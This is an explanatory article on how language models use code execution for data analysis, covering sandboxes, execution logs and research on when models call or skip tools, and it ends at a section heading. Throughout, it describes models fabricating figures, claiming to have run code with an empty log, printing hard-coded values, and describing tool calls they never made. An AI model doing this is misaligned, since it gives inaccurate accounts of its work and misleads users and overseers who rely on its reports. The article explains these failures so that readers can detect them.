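# Code execution in data analysis by language models, and the invention of data when no code is run

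## What happens when a language model analyses data with code?

Code execution is a feature of AI products in which a large language model writes a program, usually in Python, and separate software runs it and returns the output to the model. Its main use is data analysis. A person uploads a spreadsheet, asks a question in ordinary language and receives figures, tables or charts. OpenAI offers the feature in ChatGPT, Anthropic in Claude and Google in Gemini, and all three also sell it to developers building their own applications. The same models can also write a figure that no program calculated, and it looks the same as one calculated from the data.

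### Tokens, context and the tool call

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short unit of text, such as a word, part of a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model processes its whole context, which is the text available to it at that moment, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the tokens so far are x₁ to xₜ₋₁, this gives the distribution P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again.

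A language model generates numbers the same way it generates words. After "the mean delay was", some digits are more likely than others. This may be because the model has in effect calculated the mean, because the figure appears earlier in the context, or because similar sentences in the training text tended to contain numbers of about that size. Nothing in the token shows which of these reasons applies.

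A tool call interrupts this process. It is a structured request that the model writes token by token, in a fixed format that outside software recognises. Generation then stops while the software carries out the request and returns a result, which the model has no part in writing. *Code execution tool*, Anthropic's developer guide for Claude's version, includes a streaming example in which the request arrives in fragments as the model produces it, the stream pauses while the command runs, and the result arrives in a single block. When generation resumes, the result is part of the context, and the next token depends on it as well as on everything else there.

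The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that also holds the user's files. Anthropic's sandbox is a Linux container with one processor, 5 GiB of memory and preinstalled Python libraries, including pandas, which handles tables. Isolation keeps a faulty or malicious program away from the host machine and other customers' containers.

Nothing runs Python that appears in the ordinary text of an answer. A model can write a script in its reply, followed by what looks like the script's output, but the model may have written all of that output itself.

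### The analysis loop, with five delays

Suppose a firm's file, delays.csv, lists five deliveries that were 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21 days late. The mean is (3 + 5 + 8 + 13 + 21) / 5 = 10 days, and the median, the middle value, is 8 days. A manager who does not know either figure uploads the file and asks for both.

The upload puts the file in the sandbox. The model's context now holds the manager's question and, typically, the file's name. The model writes a tool call with a short program that opens the file and averages a column called "delay". There is no such column, so Python stops with an error. In Anthropic's format a result has separate fields for normal output, for error messages and for a return code, which is 0 when the command succeeds and some other number when it fails. Here the output field is empty, the error field names the missing column, and the return code is 1. All of that enters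 the context. The model then writes a second call that prints the column names, and the output includes "days_late". The third call contains this program:

```python
import pandas as pd
df = pd.read_csv("delays.csv")
print("n =", len(df))
print("mean =", df["days_late"].mean())
print("median =", df["days_late"].median())
```

The software runs it and returns:

```
n = 5
mean = 10.0
median = 8.0
```

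Now the model writes its answer: "The five deliveries were 10 days late on average, with a median of 8 days."

The model writes the "10" in that sentence as a new token; the software does not paste it in from the output. "10" is by far the most likely token because "mean = 10.0" appears a few lines above. Google's *Code execution*, the guide for Gemini, describes the same order of events in its billing rules, which count the original prompt, the generated code and the result of running it as input tokens, after which the model generates a summary. Copying two numbers from three lines of output is easy, but the model is more likely to miscopy a figure in a long answer that draws on forty outputs, and no part of the process compares the final text with what the programs printed.

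This cycle of thought, action and observation is known as ReAct. In the example, the action is the program and the observation is its output or error. In *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent*, a survey of systems that automate data analysis, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that most designs with a single model follow this pattern. Some designs use two models, one to write the code and another to review it, either at every step or once at the end.

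The length of the cycle varies. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Code Interpreter*, a model whose code fails can keep rewriting and running it until it succeeds. Google allows the model to regenerate its code up to five times after an error. Success here means that the program finished without an error message. If the file had contained a second column of numbers, such as days in transit, a program that averaged the wrong column would also have succeeded. If every attempt fails, the context contains error messages but no mean, and the manager still expects a reply.

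Much of this can happen out of the user's sight. OpenAI's reasoning models write a long internal train of thought before they answer, and in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI describes these models as using Python to analyse data during that stage. A user may therefore see the same kind of finished paragraph whether the model ran code a dozen times or not at all.

### The rows may never reach the model

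In the example, the model received the column names, a count, a mean and a median, but not the individual delays of 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21. If the manager asks for the longest delay, the model won't find the answer in its context. It can write another call, which will return 21, or it can invent a number.

When a file is large, a model normally writes code without seeing most of the data, and sometimes a developer arranges this on purpose. E2B's *Analyze data with AI*, a tutorial from a company that rents out sandboxes, uses a table of about 10,000 films. The prompt describes nine columns, asks for a line chart of average ratings over the years, and forbids the model to print or explore the data, so the model writes the program without seeing any rows. The sandbox then draws the chart, and the developer's script saves it to disk without sending it back to the model. The chart is sound evidence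 about the films if the program is correct, but anything the same model wrote about how ratings had changed would be a guess, because it has seen neither the data nor the chart.

Products differ in how much of a file enters the context at the start. Google limits an input file to the model's token window, the most text its context can hold, and returns an error for anything larger. This suggests that with Gemini the file's contents do pass through the context. With Anthropic, a developer can attach a file to the container without adding its contents to the context, so the model can answer without reading the file. Anthropic charges for container time even if the model never calls the tool, because the software loads the files beforehand.

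ChatGPT may not analyse all of a file, even if the file uploads successfully. According to OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, the file can be too large, too complex or too badly structured for complete analysis. OpenAI suggests asking about specific sheets, rows or columns when a result looks incomplete, but an incomplete result does not always look that way.

Because the sandbox is separate from the model's context, a model may also not know which files its code has saved. When Claude saves a chart or report to the designated output folder, Anthropic's software captures the file and returns it to the application, but Claude does not receive a list of the captured files. Anthropic therefore advises developers to have the model list the folder's contents in the same command that saves the file, so that the names appear in the output. Otherwise, when Claude says it has attached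 a report, it is assuming that the file is there.

A model that runs no code may therefore have seen none of the data. When asked about late deliveries, for example, it may have only the question, a file name and what it learned in training about how such reports are written. It can still write a fluent paragraph that includes a mean.

### What persists, for how long, and what the code can reach

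The conversation can outlast the sandbox. OpenAI's developer tool discards a container after 20 minutes without use, along with its files and any Python objects in memory. Half an hour after the delay analysis, "mean = 10.0" may still be in the context even though the file is gone, so the user would have to upload the file again for the model to calculate the standard deviation.

Anthropic's developer tool runs each request in a new container unless the developer passes back the identifier of an earlier one. A container lasts up to 30 days after it is created. Files are kept between requests in a reused container, but Python variables are kept only with newer versions of the tool and a particular way of calling it. Anthropic warns that when an application gives Claude a second place to run code, such as the user's own machine, Claude sometimes acts as if the two shared files and variables.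 For some data-analysis tasks, ChatGPT uses a stateful notebook, in which variables from one piece of code remain available to the next.

Time limits are short for serious data work. Gemini's code environment times out after 30 seconds. Anthropic limits the time for each tool call and, in the mode that preserves Python variables, also limits each piece of code to 90 seconds. A program that exceeds its limit returns a timeout notice and may return no figures.

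Whether the code can reach the internet depends on the product and has changed several times. Anthropic's developer container has no network access. In the Claude app, network access is a setting that Anthropic turns off by default for new Enterprise customers, while on Team plans it allows connections to package managers, the services that supply software libraries. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT's Python environment cannot make external web requests. *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026), a programmer's account of his own experiments in January, reports that ChatGPT could nonetheless install libraries through an internal relay and fetch public files with a separate download tool. By the end of August, according to a second-hand summary on news.baeke.info (2026), Willison reported that packages could no longer be installed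 in ordinary ChatGPT, but that a newer paid product, ChatGPT Work, ran code with internet access.

Knowing whether the code could reach the web helps a reader work out where a number came from. If it could not, and nobody uploaded last year's delays, then a comparison with last year came from another tool, the conversation or the model alone.

### The execution log

The execution log records what code ran and what it returned, and is separate from the model's description of them. In Anthropic's format, each result repeats the identifier of its call so that a developer can match the two. Google returns text, code and results as three separate kinds of content. Its guide gives the example of a request for the sum of the first 50 prime numbers. The answer, 5117, appears in both the program's output and the model's closing sentence, but only the output is evidence that a program calculated the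 sum.

In ChatGPT a user can open a side panel called Activity. Willison recommends it as a guard against cheating, because ChatGPT could claim in the main window to have run a command but could not fake the console logs in the panel. This is the judgement of a user who did not try to defeat the panel, but it is consistent with how these systems work, since the software writes the results. In one of his examples, he asked ChatGPT to install a software package and demonstrate it. The answer showed a single script with its output, while the panel recorded an installation, an inspection of the folder, a note that the installed files were missing, and a second installation that worked. The University of Maine System's *ChatGPT* guide points staff and students to a View Analysis option, which opens the Python code behind an answer but does not appear on every response.

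A log entry showing a program's output doesn't prove that the program calculated it. A program whose only line is `print("mean = 10.0")` calculates nothing but still leaves an entry with that output. Programmers call a number like this, typed in where the program should have worked it out, a hard-coded value. OpenAI therefore advises users to review the code and the assumptions as well as the outputs before relying on a result.

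### Four kinds of number

With the log in hand, a reader can separate four things that look alike in a finished report.

A computed figure is a number in the output of code run on the data in question, or one derived from that output by stated arithmetic. The mean of 10 days and the median of 8 are computed figures, and so is the 2-day difference between them, because both numbers are in the log and 10 − 8 = 2. The term describes only where a number came from, so a computed figure can be wrong. If the file listed the 21-day delivery twice by mistake, the program would average six rows and print about 11.8, which would still be a computed figure.

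An arithmetic slip is a mistake in calculating with real values. Suppose the manager pastes the five delays into the message and the model, without running code, adds them up to 52 and reports a mean of 10.4. Anyone with the five values can find the mistake by redoing the sum. If the model reports the correct mean of 10, the figure still rests on the model's own arithmetic, and no log supports it.

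Fabrication means presenting a result, a dataset or an action as real when no measurement, computation or action produced it. If the model never opens delays.csv and writes that the mean delay was 9.6 days, the 9.6 is a fabrication, and it would be one even if it happened to be correct. "I ran the analysis in Python" is a fabrication when the log is empty. In a less obvious case, the model cannot find the file, types five plausible delays into a program and reports their average as the firm's. The code ran and the log shows an output, but the code did not use the firm's data. The term does not imply intent, so using it does not require a view on whether a language model has intentions.

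Synthetic data is data that a program or a model generates. A manager who wants to test a chart before the real file arrives may ask for 200 made-up deliveries, and a model that supplies them, labelled as made up, has done its job. The same 200 rows, unchanged, become a fabrication once a report presents them as real deliveries.

The slip and the fabrication are the hardest pair to tell apart from the answer alone. Both 10.4 and 9.6 are wrong, and a reader needs the context and the log to see that one came from five real delays and the other from none. A test that marks only final answers counts them as the same error, and it gives full marks to a correct answer of 10 that the model made up.

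## How much does running code improve the numbers?

A model will often add up five delays correctly without running code, because the sums are few and small. Real analyses involve longer numbers and many more of them, and both make mistakes more likely.

### Why predicted digits go wrong

Take 4,837 × 6,294. Long multiplication splits it into four products and adds them up:

```
4,837 ×     4 =     19,348
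4,837 ×    90 =    435,330
4,837 ×   200 =    967,400
4,837 × 6,000 = 29,022,000
        total = 30,444,078
```

Most digits of the total depend on carries. In the hundreds column, 3 + 3 + 4 makes 10, so the 0 stays and the 1 is carried. The thousands column then comes to 24, so 2 is carried. The millions column contains only a 9, but a carry raises it to 10, so the total begins with 3 instead of 2.

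People multiply 4,837 by 6,294 from right to left because the carries move that way. A language model writes the answer, 30,444,078, from left to right, so it has to write the leading 3 before any of the digits that the carries come from. Rounding to 4,800 × 6,300 = 30,240,000 gives the length and the first two digits, and 7 × 4 = 28 gives the final 8, but there is no comparable shortcut for the 444 in the middle. If a model writes 30,424,078, it is wrong by 20,000, but few readers would question it because the length and the digits at both ends are right.

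The model can do better by writing out the four products first, because they are then in its context when it computes the total. This replaces one hard step with many easy ones, but every one has to be right. If each step is correct with probability p and mistakes are independent, all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per step and 100 steps, the final result is fully correct only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

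Adding up a column of 10,000 rows takes about 10,000 additions. To have a 50% chance of getting the total right, a model working by prediction would have to get about 99.993% of the additions right, or make one mistake in roughly 14,000. These figures assume that mistakes are independent. Real ones are not, since a model may repeat a mistake or notice one and correct it, so the figures only illustrate the problem. A processor does the same additions in a fraction of a second, and its accuracy does not decline as the column gets longer.

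### The experiments of 2022

Researchers tried handing the calculation to Python before any of the products described above existed. Two groups published the idea in November 2022, both working mainly with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code.

In *PAL* (short for "program-aided language models"), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of prompting a model. Each prompt began with a few solved examples for the model to imitate. In direct prompting, the examples gave only the answers. In chain-of-thought prompting, they worked through the problem in prose, including the arithmetic. In PAL prompting, they worked through it as a short Python program that didn't state the answer. The researchers then ran the program the model wrote and used its output as the answer. Where chain-of-thought examples already existed, they reused the same questions for PAL so that the choice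 of questions could not explain the difference in results.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Codex solved 19.7% with direct prompting, 65.6% with chain of thought and 72.0% with PAL. The gain from running the program was 6.4 percentage points, much less than the 45.9 points gained from reasoning in steps. But the numbers in GSM8K are small, and about half of them are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. Chain of thought fell to 23.1% and PAL to 61.2% (the text of the paper gives 20.1% and 61.5%).

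To check whether the larger numbers had confused the model about what the question was asking, the researchers compared its reasoning on 25 pairs of questions that differed only in the size of the numbers. The prose was nearly identical in 16 pairs, so in most of these cases the model had understood the problem and failed at the arithmetic. But PAL also lost about 11 points. Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as exactly as single digits, so that loss must have come from the programs or the altered questions.

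A further test separated the effect of running the code from the effect of writing a program. Codex wrote the program as before, but nothing ran it, and Codex had to write the result itself. It solved 23.2% of GSM8K, only slightly more than with direct prompting and far less than with chain of thought, probably because a program sets out the operations without their intermediate values, so the model has to produce the answer in one go. More than three quarters of the results Codex wrote for these simple word problems in 2022 were therefore wrong, which matters for the kind of reply described earlier, in which a model writes a script and then what looks like the script's output.

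PAL also helped with tasks closer to handling data. Accuracy rose from 73.0% to 96.7% on counting the items of one type in a list, and from 79.2% to 93.3% on questions about a small table of penguins, including some where penguins were added or removed. But the method needed a model that could already program. Chain of thought did better than PAL with text-davinci-001, an older model that was weak at code.

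Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, used nearly the same method on five sets of mathematical word problems and three sets of financial questions. The financial questions came with tables and text, all included in the prompt. Averaged over seven of the eight sets, Codex scored 42.7% with direct answers, 56.7% with chain of thought and 68.9% with programs. The gain was largest on questions whose figures ran into the millions. On FinQA, one of the financial sets, Codex scored 40.4% with chain of thought and 64.5% with programs, even though the researchers had relaxed the marking for chain of thought to allow small rounding errors.

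Chen and colleagues tested a simpler fix, using a calculator to correct the equations in the model's prose. This raised the GSM8K score only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for programs, and made no difference on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. They attribute this to the rigid way the calculator had to find and replace equations in finished prose. A program can also do things a calculator cannot, such as repeating a step 50 times in a loop or solving a cubic equation with a library.

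Both groups found that the model does better when variables have meaningful names. When Chen and colleagues replaced these names with a, b and c, the GSM8K score fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. Python runs a program the same way whatever its variables are called, so the model must have written worse programs without the meaningful names. A spreadsheet whose columns are called V1 to V40 may cause a similar problem.

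### From prompting method to product

In March 2023 OpenAI announced Code Interpreter, a ChatGPT feature that ran Python on files users uploaded, and in July it opened the feature to paying subscribers. Its main addition to Gao and colleagues' method was the loop described in the previous section. Gao and colleagues ran each program once, after the model had finished writing. They mentioned that results could be fed back to the model, but left this out for simplicity.

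The change also removed a safeguard. In PAL, the program's output was the answer, so the model could not miscopy a figure or answer without running code.

Codex learned the method from a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI instead trained o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, to call Python and other tools while reasoning. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results over many attempts. This training can also have unwanted side effects, which a later section covers.

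### A test on survey data

Word problems contain every number the model needs, but an analyst usually starts with a file. Mathematica, an American policy research organisation unrelated to the software, tested models on this kind of work with 35 questions about the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau (Dotter and Shao, 2026, *Trusting your LLM*). The models worked with the survey's public microdata, which contains the answers of individual people and households, with identifying details removed.

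The records represent different numbers of people, so the Census Bureau gives each one a weight. If record i has weight wᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 for a person who rents their home and 0 for anyone else, the share of people who rent is Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ. Suppose there are three records, with weights of 50, 120 and 30, and only the first and third people rent. Renters make up 67% of the records, but the estimate for the population is (50 + 30) / 200 = 40%.

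Some of the 35 questions were descriptive and asked for weighted estimates like this one. The others asked for causal inference (estimating how much one thing affects another) by methods common in policy analysis. Dotter and Shao compared the models' answers with validated estimates under two conditions. In the first, the models had no access to the data and could not run code, so they could only reason. In the second, they wrote Python, ran it on the real data and could refine their programs after seeing the results.

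| Type of question | Reasoning only | With data and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive (weighted population estimates) | Large errors | 75% to 92% correct, depending on the model |
| Causal inference | Large errors | A wider spread between models; ChatGPT 5.1 scored 100% |

The scores come from a companion article by Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), also titled *Trusting your LLM*. ChatGPT 5.1 is the only model they name when giving a score. When it could run code, it answered all the causal questions correctly, but not all the population estimates. This is surprising because causal questions are often more complex, but it is possibly because a population estimate depends on choosing exactly the right people, categories and weights, so a single wrong filter changes the answer. According to Nigenda and colleagues, the errors made without code were often large enough to change the conclusion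 a decision maker might draw.

The comparison measures the combined benefit of having the data and running code on it, not the effect of running code alone, because the models in the first condition had neither. The two are hard to separate in practice for a file of this size, since the microdata has millions of records, too many to fit in a model's context. Without the records, a model can only recall a published figure or guess. Mathematica's researchers treat that condition mainly as a check for leakage, which is when the answers have appeared in a model's training text. If a model could give the right estimate without seeing any data, its success with the data would be weak evidence of its skill as an analyst. The large errors suggest that the models were not simply remembering the answers.

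The differences between the models are also based on few questions. There were only 35 in total, so the gap between 75% and 92% on the descriptive ones is at most six questions in a single run. The models did worse when variables were poorly labeled or the documentation was ambiguous, which fits the 2022 finding about variable names.

### Where the gap has narrowed

Chen and colleagues later added results for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Comparing them with the Codex results shows how the benefit of Python changed as models improved.

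| Test | Model | Chain of thought | Program run in Python | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | Codex | 76.4% | 85.2% | 8.8 |
| SVAMP | GPT-4 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 0.4 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | Codex | 63.1% | 71.6% | 8.5 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 92.0% | 97.2% | 5.2 |
| AQuA (algebra) | Codex | 45.3% | 54.1% | 8.8 |
| AQuA | GPT-4 | 72.4% | 84.4% | 12.0 |
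| FinQA (financial questions) | Codex | 40.4% | 64.5% | 24.1 |
| FinQA | GPT-4 | 58.2% | 74.0% | 15.8 |

On the simplest problems, the gain from running code had almost disappeared by 2023, because GPT-4 solved nearly all of them without it. On financial questions, the gain was a third smaller with GPT-4 than with Codex but still large. On algebra it grew, perhaps because GPT-4 could write programs for problems that Codex could not. Percentage points also understate the benefit when scores are high. On GSM8K, running programs cut GPT-4's error rate from 8.0% to 2.8%, a 65% reduction, compared with 23% for Codex.

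Extra computation can close part of the gap without Python. Both groups also had Codex answer each question 40 times and took the most common answer. On GSM8K, this raised chain of thought to 78.0%, 2.4 points behind PAL with the same number of attempts. On FinQA, it hardly helped chain of thought, which reached 44.4%, against 68.1% for programs. Voting works when the correct answer turns up more often than any single wrong one. When a calculation with large numbers goes wrong in a different way each time, the correct answer may not turn up often enough to be chosen.

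Evidence suggests that newer models still had trouble following a procedure without running it. *DSR-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can work out what happens to a data structure, such as a queue or a tree, as items are added, moved and removed. The best model scored 0.46 out of 1 on the hard tasks. Models also struggled to reason about code they had written themselves, as in PAL's test without an interpreter. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the score is better evidence of what kind of task models find hard than of how hard they find it now.

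Running code also helps with statistical judgement, at least in part. *Ice Cream Doesn’t Cause Drowning* (2025), a benchmark by Du and colleagues, tests models on well-known traps in causal inference. The same models answered first from direct prompts, then from prompts that had them write and run code. Their scores improved substantially on every task with code, and the differences between models shrank. Without code, all the models had the most trouble with mediation (whether one thing affects another through something in between) and external validity (whether a result holds for other groups of people).

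In one of the benchmark's examples, a model relied on a drink's name instead of the numbers. Given identical data, it inferred that the drink was healthy when it was called "HealthPlus" and unhealthy when it was called "UltraSugar". A program that compares the health of people who drink it and people who don't returns the same difference under either name, although the model still has to interpret that difference.

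In Mathematica's less encouraging results from March 2026, models still differed clearly when all of them could run code, most of all on causal questions. The two findings are compatible, because scores can move closer together and still be far apart. Both tests require the model to choose a valid comparison, which a code interpreter does not do for it.

For short problems with small numbers that are all in the prompt, Python therefore matters less than it once did. Better arithmetic does not help with a file that the model has not read, because the model has no numbers to calculate with. None of these results gives a single figure for how much code improves data analysis, because the benefit depends on the size of the numbers, the number of steps and whether the data is in the context.

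### What running the program guarantees

A program that runs to completion adds correctly, processes every row its code specifies, and gives the same result each time it runs on the same file, unless it uses random numbers or something else that changes between runs. Decimal fractions can cause tiny rounding differences, which rarely matter in a report. Gao and colleagues describe the final answer as guaranteed to be accurate, provided the model has written the right program.

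The model is responsible for meeting that condition. In the example of the three survey records, a program that divides the number of renters by the number of records prints 67%, and one that uses the weights prints 40%. Both programs run without error and do the arithmetic correctly, but only the weighted result describes the population. Both percentages are computed figures under the definitions given earlier.

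Chen and colleagues examined 198 numerical questions from TAT-QA, another of the financial sets, where their method's answer was marked wrong. In 47% of the cases the model had put wrong values into the program, for example by taking a number from the wrong place in a table. In 33% the values were right but the calculation was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. The researchers judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all. They attributed none of the failures to Python's arithmetic.

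When the data is in a file, the program can read the values directly, so the model doesn't have to copy them. The model still has to choose the file, column, rows and formula. A wrong choice can produce a plausible wrong answer with no error message, and the exact arithmetic may make that answer look more trustworthy than it is.

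## When does a model answer without running code?

A model that has a sandbox can still answer without using it. In the usual configuration, the model chooses by starting its reply with either the marker that opens a tool call or an ordinary word such as "The". If it starts with an ordinary word, it may still make a call later, or it may write the whole reply, including any figures, without one. A developer can remove this choice or influence it, either with instructions or with a setting meant to save time and money. When these don't settle the choice, it depends on habits the model learned in training.

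### Settings and instructions

The developer of an application lists the tools a model may call. If code execution is not on the list, the model cannot run code, even if the user asks it to (a later section covers what models do in that case). According to Google, once a developer has added the tool to Gemini, the model decides when to use it.

OpenAI's interface lets developers overrule that decision with a setting called tool_choice. LangChain, which makes software for connecting applications to models, documents the setting's values. "None" limits the model to writing a message. "Auto", the default when the developer has listed tools, lets the model write a message or make one or more calls. "Required" forces at least one call, and naming a tool forces a call to it.

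The "required" setting forces a model to call a tool, but does not guarantee that the model computes its answer with code. The model can meet the requirement by running a program that only prints a hard-coded value, or by searching the web if the application offers search as well as Python. The setting also has no effect on what the model writes after the call, so the model can still add figures that no program produced.

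An instruction to run code is weaker than a setting such as tool_choice. It becomes part of the model's context, which makes a call more likely but doesn't guarantee one. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer tells the model that it is a maths tutor and should write and run code to answer questions. The wording can matter, because the tool is presented to the model as the "python tool" and not by its product name, Code Interpreter. OpenAI says that asking for "the python tool" is the most explicit way to get it. ChatGPT users, who have no tool_choice setting, can also ask for it by that name.

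A model told to use code may run it but still do most of the problem-solving without it. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* with Game 24, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to make 24. Models told to use code always did so, but they solved no more puzzles than models told to use text, and sometimes fewer. Many of their programs only checked a guess. For example, given 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-4o-mini proposed (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, calculated the result in code, got 25 and went on to another guess. The older GPT-3.5 instead wrote a program that searched through the possible orders and operations.

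### Effort

Anthropic's models have an effort setting with up to five levels, from low to max. Anthropic's developer guide, *Effort*, explains that the setting affects every token Claude produces, including tool calls. At lower levels, Claude makes fewer calls but also tends to combine several operations into one call, so fewer calls do not always mean that less code ran. The guide warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check when its instructions are long and effort is set to low.

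A developer can lower the effort level without meaning to. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so switching to the newer model lowers the effort in any application that never sets a level. The setting has the same effect in the Claude app, where Anthropic tells users that higher effort leads to more tool calls and more checking before the first reply.

Mühlbacher, of the AI company FutureSearch, noticed this in Claude Opus 4.6. He describes the comparable settings from OpenAI and Google as mainly limiting how much a model thinks, whereas Claude's also changes how many calls the model makes and how thoroughly it compares results. This is one evaluator's observation about a model that Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic's guides don't give call rates for the different levels, so how much the setting affects data analysis is unknown.

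### Missing and unnecessary calls

When the tool is available and the settings are neutral, a model can run code unnecessarily or fail to run code it needs. Chen and colleagues saw the second error when they gave GPT-4o multiplication problems of increasing size with Code Interpreter switched on. It multiplied small numbers correctly in text and ran code for very large ones. It made mistakes on numbers in between, which were too large for it to multiply reliably in text but not large enough for it to run code. The weaker models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini got every problem right because they ran code as soon as the numbers became slightly difficult.

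To count such errors, researchers first have to decide when a tool call is necessary. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, built a benchmark in which the right response may be a tool call, a follow-up question or an admission that the question cannot be answered with the available tools. They found considerable room for improvement in leading models. But one model may need a tool for a problem that another can solve without it, so Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, defined necessity separately for each model. They had four small open models answer each of 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times without a calculator, and counted the calculator as necessary if the model got the problem wrong at least once. They then gave each model a calculator and recorded whether the model called it.

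| Model | Problems that needed a call | No call made | Problems that needed no call | Called anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 578 | 140 (24%) | 3,422 | 1,526 (45%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 834 | 581 (70%) | 3,166 | 481 (15%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,623 | 1,204 (74%) | 2,377 | 335 (14%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,085 | 1,559 (75%) | 1,915 | 600 (31%) |

The four models missed a needed call on between 3.5% and 39.0% of all 4,000 problems, and made an unnecessary one on between 8.4% and 38.2%. The percentages in the table are more informative, because they show that three of the four models skipped the calculator on at least 70% of the problems where they needed it. However, the definition of need is strict, since a model that solves a problem without the calculator nine times out of ten still counts as needing it.

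Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found mostly the opposite error, unnecessary tool calls. Their benchmark covers calculation, factual knowledge and step-by-step procedures such as predicting what a program will print, at three levels of difficulty. With neutral instructions, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482, almost two per task. Telling the models to call tools only if necessary changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced the calls, including useful ones. For each one-call reduction in the average number of calls per task, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 17.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones, while Llama-3.3-70B's barely fell.

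Differences between models are just as large when they all face the same problems. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave six open models a calculator for GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers. When free to choose, Mistral Small 3.1 called it on 5% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 97%. Llama-3.2-3B scored only 2%, because it often failed to use the calculator properly. When the researchers allowed calls on only the first 20% of problems, its score rose to 14%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the best score, 65%, and called the calculator on 31% of the problems.

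Commercial models also misjudge when to call tools. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) divided the simpler word problems of GSM8K into easy and hard for each model. A problem counted as easy if the model solved it without tools in at least four of eight attempts.

| Model | Calls per easy problem | Calls per hard problem | Accuracy on hard problems without tools | Accuracy on hard problems with tools |
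|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.86 | 0.88 | 12% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 23% | 69% |

Gemini called tools about equally often whether or not it needed them, and Claude called them less often on problems it found hard. GPT-5.2 averaged at most one call per five hard problems, so it answered at least four fifths of them without a call. It gained little from having tools.

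On the easy problems, accuracy fell when tools were available, from 98% to 86% for Gemini and from 99% to 95% for GPT-5.2. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to needless tool calls cluttering the context. Part of the fall probably comes from how the problems were sorted. A problem counted as easy only if the attempts without tools had gone well, so a second round of attempts would tend to go somewhat worse, with or without tools.

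These rates do not transfer directly to data analysis. In the arithmetic tests, the question contains every number, so the worst likely result of skipping the calculator is a calculation error. If a model is asked about a file it has not read and answers without running code, any figure it gives would be a fabrication. These studies do not measure how often that happens.

### From recognising a need to making the call

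When a model answers without running code, it may have failed to detect that the problem was hard, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers have examined the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally at each token. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model needs a tool.

Sun and colleagues applied probes to the model's hidden states just before it began its reply. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the probes ranked the two correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe for whether a tool call was necessary and another for whether the model would make one. In the model's later layers, at the last token before the reply, the two signals were almost unrelated. Most of the mismatches arose between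 recognising the need and acting on it, which they call a "knowing-doing gap".

"Knowing" may be too strong a word, because a probe shows that information about difficulty is present in the model, not that the model uses it. For arithmetic, the information could be little more than the length of the numbers. Sun and colleagues still reduced tool calls by 38%, with a 1.7% loss in accuracy, by using their probe to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply. The sentence stated either that the model needed a tool or that it could solve the problem directly. This method requires access to the model's internals, so someone using ChatGPT or Claude cannot apply it.

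Changing the hidden states directly has a more limited effect. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil language model, describes a training version that made needless calls on 176 of 209 first messages from users, including a Wikipedia search in response to "hi". The developers found the direction in the hidden states that separated messages needing a tool from the rest, and subtracted it as the model wrote. Needless calls fell to 126, and the model still made all 19 calls it needed. The developers did not adopt the method, because combining it with their existing rules for tool use raised the number of usable replies only from 91 to 93 out of 159.

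Sun and colleagues asked models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Some Qwen models made fewer needless calls as a result, but the two Llama models came close to fabrication. They described calls in their text but never produced a valid one, so a reader who saw only the text could easily think the tool had run. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B.

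Training can make a model use tools more often without improving its choice of when to use them. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, the number of tool calls rose by 65%. When they also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. Rewarding only correct answers explains some unnecessary calls, but not why models fail to make calls they need. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call at all on problems they almost never solved without tools. The researchers suggest that the models in effect treated wrong answers as finished.

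### Rosidi's three files

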